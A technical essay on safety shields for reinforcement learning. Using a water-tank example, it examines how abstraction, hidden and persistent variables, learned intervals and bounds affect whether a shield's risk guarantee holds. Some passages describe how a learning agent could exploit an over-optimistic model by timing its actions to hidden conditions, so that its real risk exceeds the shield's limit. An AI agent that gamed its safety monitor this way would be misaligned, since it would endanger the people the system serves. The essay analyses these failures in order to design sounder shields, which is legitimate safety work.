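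The function β need not be exact for this, as long as applying the operator never increases it in any state. This condition makes β an upper bound on the true worst-case risk. Value iteration, the usual way to compute β, starts from 0 in every safe state and applies the operator repeatedly. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that stopping it early gives a lower bound, which cannot support a guarantee, so they use variants that approach the solution from above.

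A second theorem concerns optimality. If β is exact, every policy that is safe in the robust MDP can pass through the shield unchanged. If β is too high by at most d, the loss depends on

```
ε = d / (d + p − β(initial state))
```

If rewards lie between −Z and Z and the discount factor is γ, the shield lowers expected return by at most 2Zε/(1 − γ). For p = 0.2, an unavoidable initial risk of 0 and d = 0.01, ε is about 0.05. The proof uses a policy that follows the desired one with probability 1 − ε and a safe fallback otherwise.

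The budget also distinguishes this shield from the one by Reed and Lahijanian, who compute the largest set of policies that keeps an interval MDP safe by removing actions from a list for each state. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls such shields sound but overly conservative. A fixed list allows opening at 94 either every time or never. If the list allowed it every time, an agent could repeat the risk until the tank overflowed, so the list has to exclude this action for any tolerated risk below 1, whereas the budget allows it twice.

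### Which real states the model may merge

The robust shield can work on abstract states, but the proofs require all real states merged into one abstract state to have the same labels and available actions. For every action, these real states must also induce the same set of distributions over next abstract states.

The coins in the Pacman experiments pass this test for the same reason as the dots in Jansen and colleagues' version of the game, but the tank's residents do not. At level 94 with the valve opening, an empty house induces the distribution in the left column of the table and an occupied house induces the one in the right column, so the two sets have one member each and are different. The second property is the probabilistic form of the condition for deleting a variable without replacement. The definition as it stands therefore covers variables like the heater's consumption but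 excludes every omitted variable that affects the abstract state's transition probabilities.

Widening the sets beforehand solves the problem. For each action a, the widened model assigns every real state (x, h) the abstract set U(x, a), the union over all hidden values. If the real environment is itself a robust MDP, the union includes the whole set that each hidden value induces. From (x, h), the widened model allows every distribution over next real states whose abstract part belongs to U(x, a). Two real states with the same x therefore induce the same abstract set. If they also have the same labels and actions, the abstraction meets the definition, and the soundness theorem applies to the widened model.

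The widened model allows the real distribution from (x, h), because that distribution's abstract part is the member of U(x, a) that belongs to h. The real environment is therefore one strategy of the opponent, which can choose each distribution using the whole history, including hidden values. Since the shield is sound against every strategy of the opponent, it is sound in the real environment.

The argument also covers an agent that can observe h. Let Yₜ be the budget at step t, and suppose that the agent knows the entire real history up to that point. It picks a pair (a, v) that the shield accepts, and the next abstract state follows some distribution μ in U(x, a). Then

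```
expected Yₜ₊₁, given the whole real history and (a, v)
    =  Σ_x′ μ(x′) · v(x′)
    ≤  max over ν in U(x, a) of  Σ_x′ ν(x′) · v(x′)
    ≤  Yₜ
```

Even if the agent uses h to choose among accepted pairs, its choice stays within the budget, because each accepted pair does so under every distribution in the set. If the agent chooses at random, the same inequality holds on average over its choices.

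An averaged model puts the risk of opening at 94 at about 5%, so a shield with a budget of 6% would allow the action. But an agent with a motion sensor may learn to open at 94 only when nobody is home, for example because a full tank is worth more when the family returns. Its real risk is then 12.5%, about twice the budget. The union shield assigns a risk of 12.5% to opening at 94 whether or not anyone is home, so it blocks the action. It therefore also blocks an agent that would open at 94 only when someone is home, even though that agent's risk is under 2%.

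The optimality theorem also assumes that every sequence of abstract states and actions matches at most one sequence of real states. Pacman's coins satisfy this assumption because the player's path determines which coins are gone. A variable that changes at random violates it, even if the variable has no effect on safety.

Suppose the electricity price is high or low with equal probability, the model omits it, and the tolerated risk is 10%. A policy that takes a 20% risk when the price is low and none when it is high meets the limit overall. But both prices lead to the same abstract state, so the shield has to give them the same risk budget of 10% and blocks the policy. The shield stays sound but is no longer as permissive as it could be.

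### Learning the sets from samples

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also gives a method for estimating the sets from a simulator when the designer does not know them. For each state and action, the method samples transitions and counts how often each next state occurs. The Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard statistical procedure, then gives bounds on each transition probability that miss the true value with probability at most τ. If there are at most ψ transitions to estimate, all the bounds are correct at once with probability at least 1 − ψτ. A shield computed from the resulting interval MDP is sound with the same confidence.

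This result assumes an abstraction with the two properties above, so that each pair of abstract state and action has one true distribution to estimate. If an omitted variable affects safety, no such distribution exists, and the samples may reflect only an average over its values.

Even if the model omits no state variables, samples alone cannot prove that a transition is absent. Suppose 20,000 seconds of simulation from some state contain no jump to an overflow. With τ = 0.05, the upper bound on the jump's probability is still about 0.00018. If the same bound applied in every state, the opponent could choose this probability every second, and an overflow within a day would be almost certain. No shield could then meet the specification, even though no overflow was observed.

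The usual remedy is to assume a minimum probability p_min for every transition that exists. If the lower bounds on the probabilities of the observed next states add up to more than 1 − p_min, any other next state would have a probability below p_min and is therefore ruled out. The number of samples this takes depends on how spread out the outcomes are. With the valve closed and nobody at home, the level never changes, and 368 samples are enough for a p_min of 0.01. With the valve open and someone at home, there are three outcomes to bound. If their observed frequencies are exactly ¼, ½ and ¼, 20,000 samples can only exclude other transitions with a probability of 2% or more, and excluding those of 1% or more takes roughly 72,000.

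The designer has to set p_min from knowledge of the environment, because most samples of this size would contain no surge even if surges occurred in one second out of a million. Alternatively, the designer can list the possible transitions and estimate only their probabilities. Both options require an assumption about what the environment can do, as folding does about the range of the outflow. A later section covers what happens when that assumption fails.

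Reed and Lahijanian learn an interval MDP for systems with continuous states, where no table of counts is possible. They assume that the system follows

```
next state = f(state, action) + noise
```

with an unknown function f. A neural network combined with Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that reports the uncertainty of its own predictions, estimates f from data. They divide the state space into regions, and their probability intervals cover the prediction error, the noise and the unknown position within a region. As in Brorholt's grid, the opponent picks that position again at every step. They prove that the resulting shield is sound and test it on several nonlinear systems, including a spacecraft with a six-dimensional state.

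They criticise earlier shields built from observed frequencies because the guarantees hold for the estimated MDP and not necessarily for the real system. Instead of p_min, their own guarantee assumes that the function f is smooth, with a known limit on how strongly it can vary, and that the noise stays within a known range. They justify limiting the noise by noting that with unlimited noise the probability of staying in a bounded region forever is zero. The noise term must include any hidden quantity that affects the next state.

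### Robust shields against point estimates

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* compares four shields in its experiments. The first uses the true MDP. The second applies the method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues to point estimates, treating observed frequencies as the true probabilities. The other two are robust shields built from learned intervals. For one, the designer supplies the list of possible transitions, and for the other, the list is inferred using p_min.

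| Task | Safety requirement | Required probability | States in the shield model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | At most 50 uses of the fast setting | 0.5 | 1,040 |
| Media streaming, alternative | Danger level at most 20 | 0.5 | 2,222 |
| Gridworld | Never enter a bomb cell | 0.5 | 225 |
| Gridworld with medics | After a bomb, reach a medic cell within 10 steps and be in one a step later | 0.99 | 4,950 |
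| Pacman | Avoid the ghost | 0.95 | 4,624 |
| Slippery Pacman | Avoid the ghost | 0.5 | 4,624 |

In media streaming, the agent fills a buffer of 20 data packets and loses reward whenever the buffer runs empty. Packets leave with probability 0.7 per step and arrive with probability 0.9 on the fast setting and 0.1 on the slow one. In the alternative version, the fast setting tends to raise a separate danger level and the slow one tends to lower it. The buffer has no effect on the danger level, so the shield model omits it, which reduces 44,440 possible observations to 2,222 states. The soundness theorem covers this task, but the optimality theorem does not strictly cover it because the buffer fills and empties at random.

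The Pacman map has 28 free cells, so there are up to 2²⁸ arrangements of coins. The shield model omits all of them. In the slippery version, the player's chosen move fails with probability 0.1.

The learning step used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. With few samples, the intervals were sometimes too wide for any robust shield to meet the requirement, as in slippery Pacman. Once a robust shield existed, the agents satisfied the specification at least as often as required. Their rewards were lower at first but approached those obtained with the fully informed shield as the number of samples increased. Agents using the shield built on point estimates often earned high rewards from the start, but with small and moderate numbers of samples they frequently missed the required probability, for example in Pacman.

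The point-estimate shield's failures are more informative than the robust shields' success, which already follows from the theorem. The measurements are also fairly coarse. Each evaluation used 15 episodes, so a single violation lowers the observed success rate to 93%, below the 95% required for Pacman. Averaging over three training runs helps only a little.

The experiments also need a simulator that can start from any state, including dangerous ones. Sampling each of Pacman's 4,624 abstract states 20,000 times takes about 92 million simulated transitions per action. None of the tasks omits a variable that affects safety, so the experiments do not test the union construction.

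The robust shields in the experiments were also stricter than the theory requires. The implementation adds the same margin to β in every next state instead of letting the agent distribute its budget freely. For the tank with a budget of 0.2, this leaves 0.075 at levels 94 and 95 after an opening at 94, so the agent could then open there once rather than twice.

### Keeping the agent's choices apart from the abstraction's

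Robust shields use only an upper bound on the risk. A related method from model checking also gives a lower bound, and the two bounds together show how much an omission matters. *Game-based Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2006) turns an abstracted MDP into a two-player game with chance moves. One player makes the choices available in the original MDP, and the other makes those that arise because the abstraction has merged states. For the tank, the first player operates the valve and the second decides whether the residents are at home.

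*The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020), which describes a widely used verification program, explains that the agent's choices should be kept separate from the environment's because merging them gives very loose bounds. At level 94, with the valve closed and free to move, the agent can keep the risk over the next three seconds at 0 by leaving the valve closed. If one player controlled both the valve and the residents, the analysis could only place the risk between 0 and 12.5%, because that player might open the valve while nobody is home.

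With separate players, the analyst solves the game twice, once with the second player working against the first and once with both working together. For the decision to open at 94, this gives a risk between 1/64, if the residents are always at home, and 1/8, if they are always away. A shield must use the upper value, but the engineer can use the lower one to judge whether more detail could help. With a tolerated risk of 1%, opening at 94 would be too dangerous even with the residents at home, so adding them to the model would be pointless. With a tolerated risk of 5%, opening would be acceptable with the residents at home but not with them away, so a sensor in the house might be worth its price. Storm automates the first part of this reasoning by splitting abstract states and solving the game again until the bounds are close enough.

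*Strategy Synthesis in POMDPs via Game-Based Abstractions* (2017) considers a robot among obstacles that move unpredictably, and abstracts the model by merging states. The robot controls neither the obstacles nor the choices that merging introduces, so a single opponent can control both, and the game needs two players instead of three. Folding likewise gives one opponent both the household's unpredictable behaviour and the variables that the modeler has left out.

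The second player's choice can also be a position instead of a separate hidden quantity. In *Temporal Logic Control for Stochastic Linear Systems using Abstraction Refinement* (2014), an abstract state is a region of a continuous space. The controller picks an action, and the second player picks the exact point within the region, which determines the distribution of the next state. This is the union over h, with h as the position inside the region. There are infinitely many points, but the analysis there only has to distinguish them by the set of regions that can come next with positive probability, and there are finitely many such sets.

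## Hidden variables that persist over time

A household that draws water in one second will probably still be drawing water in the next. This correlation does no harm in a shield model that only lists sets of possible outcomes, because it just rules out some of the runs the model allows. But in a model with probabilities, it can make the estimated risk far too low, even if every probability in the model is correct.

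### Fresh draws, persistence and feedback

Some hidden variables take a fresh value at every step, independent of everything that came before. Others persist, so their present value carries information about later ones, and in the extreme case the value is constant. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (Bruns-Smith, 2021) gives an example of each kind. A central bank that adjusts its policy every quarter faces oil price shocks, and an earthquake in an oil field this quarter presumably has no bearing on next quarter's shocks. Hospital records may omit a patient's socio-economic status, which rarely changes between visits.

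A hidden variable can also depend on the agent's past actions. Suppose the water flowing into the tank is cold, people run baths mainly while the stored water is hot, and the shield model omits the temperature. The temperature depends on how much water the agent let in over the past half hour, so the household's demand depends partly on those earlier actions. Records made under a different controller may show a level of demand that the new agent will never encounter.

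### Closing the valve at level 3

The folded shield blocks closing the valve below level 4. A shield that tolerates some risk might allow it at level 3, where the tank runs dry only if the household draws a full litre in each of the three seconds for which the valve must stay closed. Suppose that demand in any given second is 0 or 1 litre with equal probability, and that it keeps its value from one second to the next with probability q. If the agent closes the valve at a moment unrelated to demand, the risk is

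```
½ · q · q
```

because demand is high in the first second with probability ½ and must then stay high twice.

| Probability q that demand keeps its value | Risk if the agent closes at an unrelated moment | Risk if the agent closes just after a second of high demand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 (fresh draws) | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.729 |
| 1 (constant) | 0.5 | 1 |

In every row demand is high half the time or, if it is constant, in half of all houses.

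Suppose the shield tolerates a risk of 0.2. An averaged model assumes that a closed tank loses a litre with probability ½ each second, independently of earlier seconds. It puts the risk at 1/8, so the shield permits closing the tank. The real risk is about 0.4 for q = 0.9 and 0.5 for constant demand.

Widening the single probability to an interval of 0.45 to 0.55 helps little. The worst case is then 0.55³ ≈ 0.166, so the shield still permits closing. The real risk exceeds that figure once q is above 0.58, and exceeds the tolerated risk once q is above about 0.63. At q = 0.63, a stretch of high demand lasts less than three seconds on average, much less time than it takes to fill a bath.

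Folding the probabilities value by value, as in the union construction, gives a different answer. The level falls with probability 1 if demand is high in the coming second and 0 if it is low. The interval is therefore 0 to 1, so the worst-case risk is 1 and the shield blocks closing.

The last column of the table shows what a learning agent can do when the model is too optimistic. Cold inflow cools the bathwater, so an agent whose reward depends on the temperature of the water people draw may learn to close the valve exactly when someone is bathing. With constant demand, each closing empties the tank. The agent doesn't need a flow meter, because if the water level doesn't rise for one second while the valve is open, demand must be high.

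Correlation can also lower the risk. In the first row, the household's demand usually switches every second, perhaps because a machine fills in short pulses, and closing the valve at level 3 is almost harmless. Strong persistence also lowers the risk if the agent repeats the manoeuvre often enough. Under fresh draws, six closings at unrelated moments empty the tank at least once with probability 1 − (7/8)⁶ ≈ 0.55. In a house with constant demand, the probability stays at ½ however often the agent closes the valve, because either the first closing empties the tank or none does. Someone who knows only that demand is high half the time can't tell whether the averaged model underestimates the risk.

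When the agent's actions affect demand, the error can grow as the agent learns. Suppose demand is drawn afresh each second and is high with probability 0.8 while the water is hot and 0.2 while it is cold. The previous controller kept the water hot half the time, so demand is again high in half of the recorded seconds. The risk of closing at level 3 was 0.26 under that controller, the average of 0.8³ and 0.2³. It rises to 0.51 under an agent that keeps the water hot all day.

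### Probabilities given the past

The probability ½ is a marginal probability, an average over everything the model leaves out. The risk of a sequence of events depends on the conditional probability of each event given the earlier ones. If q is 0.9 and the level has fallen in the first second, it falls again with probability 0.9. An interval around ½ allows for error in the frequency of high demand but not for this dependence.

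A shield with a violation budget remains sound if its sets contain the right conditional probabilities:

```
the distribution of xₜ₊₁, given everything the agent has observed
up to step t and its action aₜ, lies in 𝒫(xₜ, aₜ)
```

Under this condition, the distribution of the next abstract state, conditional on all the agent's information, is still in the set. The expected next budget is therefore at most the current one for every choice the shield accepts, and the earlier proof still holds.

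The condition requires less than the union construction provides, because it excludes whatever the agent cannot find out. If demand is drawn afresh each time and the agent learns it only afterwards, the single probability ½ is enough. If demand keeps its value with probability 0.9, the set must run from 0.1 to 0.9. The worst-case risk is then 0.9³ = 0.729, which is the actual risk for an agent that closes just after a second of high demand. If demand is constant, the set must be the full interval from 0 to 1.

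The full interval is also necessary if the agent can observe the coming second's demand before it acts, even when demand is drawn afresh each second. By closing only when that demand is high, the agent doubles the risk from 1/8 to 1/4.

A designer who wants to permit closing at level 3 with a tolerated risk of 0.2 could replace the interval from 0 to 1 with a narrower one whose upper end is below 0.585. The designer would then have to show that the probability of high demand never exceeds that upper end, whatever the agent has observed, but in a real household with a bath it plainly does.

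### When averaging is correct

Research on off-policy evaluation, which uses records made under one policy to estimate how well another would perform, contains precise results about averaging. The hidden variables in this research are confounders, which influence both the recorded actions and what happened next. For example, a doctor may have chosen a treatment because of something missing from the patient's file.

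Bruns-Smith considers a confounder u drawn afresh at every step from the same distribution p(u). If the policy under evaluation depends only on the observed state x, the observed part of the process is itself an MDP, called the marginal MDP. This is the averaged model again, whose transition probabilities are the mean of P(x′ | x, a, u) over u, with weights p(u) that do not depend on x. Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders*, allow the distribution of u to vary with the current observed state. They call a confounder memoryless if its next value is independent of the previous state, the previous action and its own previous value. For such confounders, they prove that the real process and the marginal MDP produce the same distribution over sequences of observed states and actions.

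Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, use the word "memoryless" differently. Their definition compares the long-run frequency of each combination of observed state and hidden value under the recorded policy and under the new one. The ratio of the two may depend on the observed state but must be the same for every hidden value. They say this excludes confounders that past actions influence but allows constant ones, such as socio-economic status.

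Bruns-Smith treats the fresh-draw assumption as corresponding to theirs, but shows that the reduction fails when the confounder is constant. The next observed state then depends on the whole history, which carries information about the constant, and the problem becomes a POMDP. Bruns-Smith and Zhou's definition also excludes constants. Whether a theorem about "memoryless" confounders covers a household with constant demand therefore depends on whose definition it uses.

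Allowing constant hidden variables also seems too permissive under Kallus and Zhou's own condition. Suppose a gauge shows only "low" or "normal". In one type of house, the next reading is low with probability ½ whatever the agent does. In the other, it is low with probability ½ if the agent fills the tank and ¾ if it saves water. Switching from always filling to always saving leaves the share of low readings unchanged in the first type of house and multiplies it by 1.5 in the second. The ratio therefore depends on the type of house, even though the type never changes. Kallus and Zhou also assume that the long-run behaviour does not depend on where the process starts, which is hard to reconcile with a hidden value that never changes from its starting value.

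These results concern the value of a policy, but some also apply to shields. If safety depends only on the observed state, two processes with the same distribution over observed sequences also have the same probability of a violation. With memoryless confounders in the sense of Bruns-Smith and Zhou, an averaged model therefore gives the correct risk for any policy that depends only on the observed state. Remembering earlier observed states gives an agent no advantage, since past draws of the confounder contain no information about the next one.

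However, a shield has to work for every agent that might operate behind it, and the result does not cover agents that can sense the hidden variable. Kallus and Zhou's bounds are even less suitable for a shield because they concern average reward over an infinite run, whereas a tank that runs dry even once violates its specification, regardless of its average performance afterwards.

### Testing for persistence

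Bruns-Smith and Zhou point out that their assumption is testable because it implies that the observed transitions are Markovian. For the tank, an engineer could keep the valve closed and compare how often the level falls after a one-second step in which it fell with how often it falls after a step in which it didn't. With fresh draws, both frequencies are ½. With q = 0.9, they are 0.9 and 0.1, and a few minutes of data would be enough to detect the difference.

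Testing only neighbouring seconds is not enough, though. Suppose a quarter of all houses draw water constantly, while the rest draw it in one second out of three, in a fixed rhythm. Demand is then high in ¼ + ¾ × ⅓ = ½ of all seconds. Across all houses, the level falls in half of the seconds that follow a fall and in half of those that don't, so demand looks independent from one second to the next. Yet closing at level 3 empties the tank in every house that draws constantly. The risk is ¼, twice the averaged model's figure and above the tolerated 0.2. The engineer would have to look at three seconds in a row to notice the pattern.

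### Records made by someone who knew more

Even when the hidden variable is a fresh draw, records can give the wrong average. Suppose a caretaker used to operate the tank and could hear when someone turned on a tap. When she was free to move the valve, she closed it with probability 0.1 if demand in the coming second was high and 0.9 if it was low. Bruns-Smith and Zhou express the frequency that appears in such records as

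```
P_obs(x′ | x, a) = Σ_u P(x′ | x, a, u) · P(u | x) · π(a | x, u) / π(a | x)
```

where π(a | x, u) is the probability that the recorded policy chose action a when the hidden value was u, and π(a | x) is its average over u. The final factor is the bias. Here it is 0.1 / 0.5 for high demand, so in the records the level falls in only 10% of the seconds that follow a decision to close.

The caretaker had to keep the valve closed for the next two seconds, so the records for those seconds correctly show a fall half the time. The estimated risk of closing at level 3 is therefore 0.1 × ½ × ½ = 0.025, a fifth of the real risk of 1/8.

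More data of the same kind would not help. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (Kausik, Lu and colleagues, 2022) constructs two environments with confounders that are redrawn at every step. The two produce identical records if the policies that generated those records differ in a suitable way, but the value of a new policy still differs between them by an amount proportional to the number of steps.

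Analysts can at least bound the bias by assuming a limit on how strongly the recorded policy reacted to the hidden variable. Bruns-Smith and Zhou express this limit as a number Λ, the largest factor by which knowing the hidden value may multiply or divide the odds of an action. The caretaker's odds of closing are 1 to 1 on average and 1 to 9 when demand is high, so Λ must be at least 9. For a recorded frequency of 0.1 and Λ = 9, their bounds put the true probability of a fall between 0.056 and 0.5, which just includes the true value. With Λ = 3 the interval would end at 0.2, and the shield would still underestimate the risk.

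Over all states and actions, these intervals form a robust MDP with rectangular sets, so a robust shield can use them. But an analyst cannot determine the right Λ from the records. Bruns-Smith and Zhou suggest comparing the hidden variable with recorded ones. An analyst who finds that smoking corresponds to Λ = 1.5, and does not believe any hidden variable has twice smoking's explanatory power, might choose Λ = 3. The guarantee therefore depends on an informed judgement about people's behaviour.

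### Persistence in the records

Persistence causes errors in value estimates even when the recorded policy ignored the hidden variable. Kausik and colleagues study fitted-Q evaluation, a common method that works backwards through time and estimates the value of each state from single recorded transitions. In their example, the true value of a policy grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the method's estimate grows no faster than the logarithm of that number, even with unlimited data.

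The tank shows how such an error can arise. With constant demand, single transitions collected from many houses show only that a closed tank loses a litre half the time. Suppose the agent closes the valve at level 10 and it has to stay closed for ten seconds. A calculation from single transitions would put the risk at (½)¹⁰, about 0.1%, but the real risk is 50% because demand in each house stays the same throughout.

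Kausik and colleagues also show that constants are easier to handle than persistent variables in general. If a hidden value stays the same throughout each recorded run, an algorithm can sort the runs into clusters, one for each value, and estimate each cluster's transition probabilities. The runs must be long, and any two hidden values must lead to noticeably different behaviour in at least one situation that occurs often enough. They tested the approach on a simulator of sepsis patients after hiding which patients had diabetes, and it clearly outperformed methods that ignored the hidden condition.

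The algorithm ends by averaging the policy's value over the clusters. A shield designer should probably stop before that step. Closing at level 3 with constant demand has an average risk of ½, but the risk is 1 in one type of house and 0 in the other. A shield installed in a particular house must either identify the type of house, as in the models with several possible environments, or assume the worse type.

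### Samples that depend on one another

Another weakness of learned intervals is that the Clopper-Pearson formula, like most of its kind, assumes independent samples. *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Starre, Loog and Oliehoek, 2022) proves that samples can be dependent when the agent gathering them observes only abstract states, even if the real environment is an ordinary MDP.

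Their counterexample has four states and one action. The agent cannot distinguish states 1 and 2 and sees both as A. From state 1 the process moves to B with probability 0.6 and to C otherwise, and from state 2 it moves to B with probability 0.4. After B it returns to state 1, and after C to state 2. Starting from state 1, the first departure from A leads to B with probability 0.6, and the second does so with probability

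```
0.6 · 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.52
```

If the two samples were independent, both would lead to B with probability 0.6 × 0.52 = 0.312. The actual probability is 0.36, because a first move to B returns the process to state 1, where B is again the more likely destination.

This kind of dependence makes intervals too narrow. About 400 independent seconds give a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.55 around a frequency of ½. If demand keeps its value from one second to the next with probability 0.9, a frequency estimated from consecutive seconds has about nine times the variance, and the same precision takes roughly 3,500 seconds.

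Starre and colleagues handle the dependence between samples with an inequality for martingale differences, which are errors that average zero given the earlier ones but need not be independent. Their bound needs around four times as many samples as the usual one for the same accuracy. But the estimate converges to an average that weights each hidden state by how often the agent visited it while collecting data. In the tank, that average is ½. With more data, the interval shrinks around ½ and the worst-case risk the shield computes for closing at level 3 approaches 1/8, but the model is still wrong.

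They also prove a performance guarantee for the learning algorithm R-MAX when it uses such a model. The guarantee assumes that the merged states behave similarly, and it weakens as the largest difference between them grows. High and low demand differ as much as two hidden values can, because one makes a fall certain and the other makes it impossible.

A simulator that restarts before every sample, like the one used to learn the robust shields, produces independent samples if it also redraws the hidden variable each time. Those samples can't show the effect of persistence. An engineer would do better to simulate whole closings, letting demand evolve over the three seconds, and count how many empty the tank. For q = 0.9 this would give the risk of 0.405, though only for an agent that times its closings as the simulation does.

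### Opponents with more freedom than nature

The union construction avoids these errors by letting the opponent choose the hidden value again at every step. In most real environments the hidden value cannot change that freely, so the shield may block actions because of sequences that rarely occur.

Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, limit the opponent's freedom with a counter. Their model contains nominal probabilities, which normally apply, and for each state a set of alternatives. The opponent may replace the nominal probabilities with an alternative at most D times. For closing at level 3, suppose that demand is normally a fresh draw and that each intervention makes it high for one second. The worst-case risks are then:

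| Interventions allowed | Nominal probability of high demand ½ | Nominal probability of high demand 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

If high demand is normally rare, a shield that tolerates a risk of 0.2 can permit closing even against an opponent with two interventions, but it would block closing against an unrestricted opponent.

The calculation adds the number d of remaining interventions to the state. Mannor and colleagues write it for rewards. For the risk βₖ of a violation within k steps, starting from a safe state, the same recursion is

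```
βₖ(x, d) = min over a of the larger of
     Σ_x′ p₀(x′ | x, a) · βₖ₋₁(x′, d)
     max over p in the set of alternatives of  Σ_x′ p(x′) · βₖ₋₁(x′, d − 1)
```

where p₀ is the nominal distribution and the second line applies only if d is at least 1. The model becomes D + 1 times as large, which is often affordable.

In another version of their model, the opponent must decide in advance which states will deviate. Mannor and colleagues prove that computing the best policy is NP-hard in this version, even though it sounds easier to defend against. The problem is hard because the choices in different states are coupled. The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) cover the model among several special classes of non-rectangular sets.

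Persistent hidden variables undermine the justification that Mannor and colleagues give for the counter's limit D, which assumes that each step deviates independently with a small probability. If that probability is 0.001 per second, their formula gives at most 11 deviations in an hour with 99% confidence. Suppose instead that the same share of seconds deviates, but in bursts of one minute. About 6% of hours then contain a burst, with up to 60 deviations in a row, so the limit of 11 fails far more often than 1% of the time. The designer would have to count bursts instead of deviating seconds, and allow each burst to last as long as a real one can.

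The agent must also be able to recognise a deviation afterwards. Mannor and colleagues give the example of a helicopter pilot, who notices a storm. In the tank, if demand is normally high half the time, a fall of one litre is ordinary, so the shield can't determine whether the opponent has used up an intervention. For each closing, it can assume that all D interventions are still available, which is safe but gives up part of the benefit.

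Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability*, study opponents that must keep their first choice. In their delivery drone example, a dented blade causes drift with an unknown but fixed probability, which they call full stickiness. Changing wind causes drift with a probability that varies during the flight, which they call zero stickiness. In an intermediate case, a city may try out different positions for monitors in its no-fly zones before settling on one, after which the drone's chance of detection stays fixed.

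In a robust MDP with rectangular sets, the distinction does not affect the optimal value over a finite number of steps or with discounting, a result Bovy and colleagues take from Iyengar. The agent needs no memory, so the opponent has no reason to change its choice when the same state and action recur.

A household with constant habits can still be less dangerous than the free opponent. The theorem requires the opponent to repeat its choice only when the same state and action recur. Closing at level 3 and opening at level 94 happen in different states, so the opponent can have the tank's residents at home for one manoeuvre and away for the other. The combined risk therefore stays at about 23%, compared with 14% for residents who never change their habits. With a tolerated risk of 20%, only the 14% figure would permit both manoeuvres.

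Under partial observability, it matters whether the opponent must repeat its choice or may change it. An agent with memory can learn from an opponent that has to stay consistent, while an opponent that may react to what has happened can do more damage. Bovy and colleagues give a small robust POMDP where the agent can guarantee an expected reward of 66⅔ against a fixed choice but only 65½ against a changing one. In another of their examples, the order of moves has a much larger effect. The agent can guarantee 150 if the opponent must commit before seeing the agent's action, but only 30 if the opponent moves second.

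A shield designer can make two mistakes about whether a hidden variable persists. If a dented blade causes a constant drift but the model lets the drift change, the shield restricts the drone more than necessary. If the model treats the drift as fixed and a second blade is damaged during the flight, the shield keeps using an estimate made before that damage and may let the drone fly closer to a wall than is now safe.

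## Effects larger than the assumed bounds

The folded shield protects the tank only while a hidden variable's effect in each step stays within the bound assumed in the model, whether the variable persists or changes every second. For the inflow through an open valve, that bound is 1 to 2 litres per second. Suppose the mains pressure jumps and 3 litres come in during one second. If the agent has just opened the valve at level 93 and nobody is drawing water, the tank gains 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 litres before the valve may close again, so it reaches 100 and overflows.

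To allow for k such seconds within one three-second hold, the designer has to lower the limit for opening to 93 − k, because the tank can gain 6 + k litres during the hold. For k = 3 the limit is 90, the same as in a model that assumes an inflow of up to 3 litres every second. The correction is easy once someone has thought of the surge, but a model with a bound of 2 contains no sign that a surge can happen.

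A wider bound on the inflow reduces the operating range by only 3 litres, but a wider bound on the outflow can make a shield impossible. If the household could draw 2 litres a second, the tank would lose a litre a second even with the valve open and an inflow of 1 litre a second. The opponent could keep this up until a tank of any size was empty, although a real household draws that much water only briefly.

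*Resilient Abstraction-Based Controller Design* (Samuel, Mallik and colleagues, 2020) describes the same dilemma for a robot that serves coffee in an office and sometimes drives through spilled water. No controller can guarantee that the coffee is served if the model allows for spilled water everywhere at all times, but the robot may hit a door frame if the model leaves the water out. *Identifying and exploiting tolerance to unexpected jumps in synthesized strategies* (Dathathri, Livingston and Murray, 2016) likewise warns that adding disturbances to a model can be too conservative for synthesis to succeed. Designers therefore have good reason to keep bounds tight, so it is important to know how far each bound can be trusted.

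### Where bounds come from

Some bounds come from physics. The flow through a given opening grows roughly with the square root of the pressure, so a valve that passes 2 litres a second at 3 bar would need 6.75 bar to pass 3 litres. An engineer who knows that the pressure never exceeds 3 bar can rule out a surge to 3 litres a second. But the bound on the inflow then depends on that pressure limit, so it no longer holds if the pressure regulator fails.

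Other bounds come from data sheets, which usually state a nominal value and a tolerance. If the valve can exceed its rated 2 litres per second by 10%, three seconds of filling can add 6.6 litres. A tank that starts at exactly 93 litres then reaches at most 99.6 and does not overflow. If the gauge also rounds down, a reading of 93 can mean 93.9 litres. The tank would then reach 99.9 litres at the rated flow, which is still safe, but 100.5 at the higher flow, which overflows it.

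The bound on the outflow probably rests on expert judgement. The engineer who set it may have considered one bath filling at a time, but not a house full of guests or a burst pipe. The bound reflects the situations the engineer thought of, and the agent may operate the tank in others.

A bound taken from measurements is likely to be too small even under normal conditions, because the largest measured value usually falls short of the true maximum. If the inflow varies evenly between 1 and 2 litres a second, the largest of 20 independent readings is about 1.95 on average. A designer who took that as the limit would allow opening at 94.1 litres, expecting three seconds of inflow to add less than 5.9 litres, but the real inflow can add 6 and overflow the tank.

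### Successors found by simulation

Some tools use sampling to construct the whole shield model. *UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents one for systems with continuous states and complicated dynamics. The tool divides the state space into cells and places a regular pattern of sample states in each. It simulates each action from every sample until the agent's next choice. Every cell where a simulation ends becomes a possible next cell, and the tool then solves the usual safety game.

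The resulting model contains only transitions that occurred in a simulation. If the simulator is numerically accurate, the model underapproximates the true transitions, whereas folding overapproximates them. Brorholt and colleagues accept this because no algorithm can compute the exact successors in every case for systems as general as theirs. They acknowledge that the model may miss random behaviour in rare corner cases, and let the user choose how many times to repeat each simulation.

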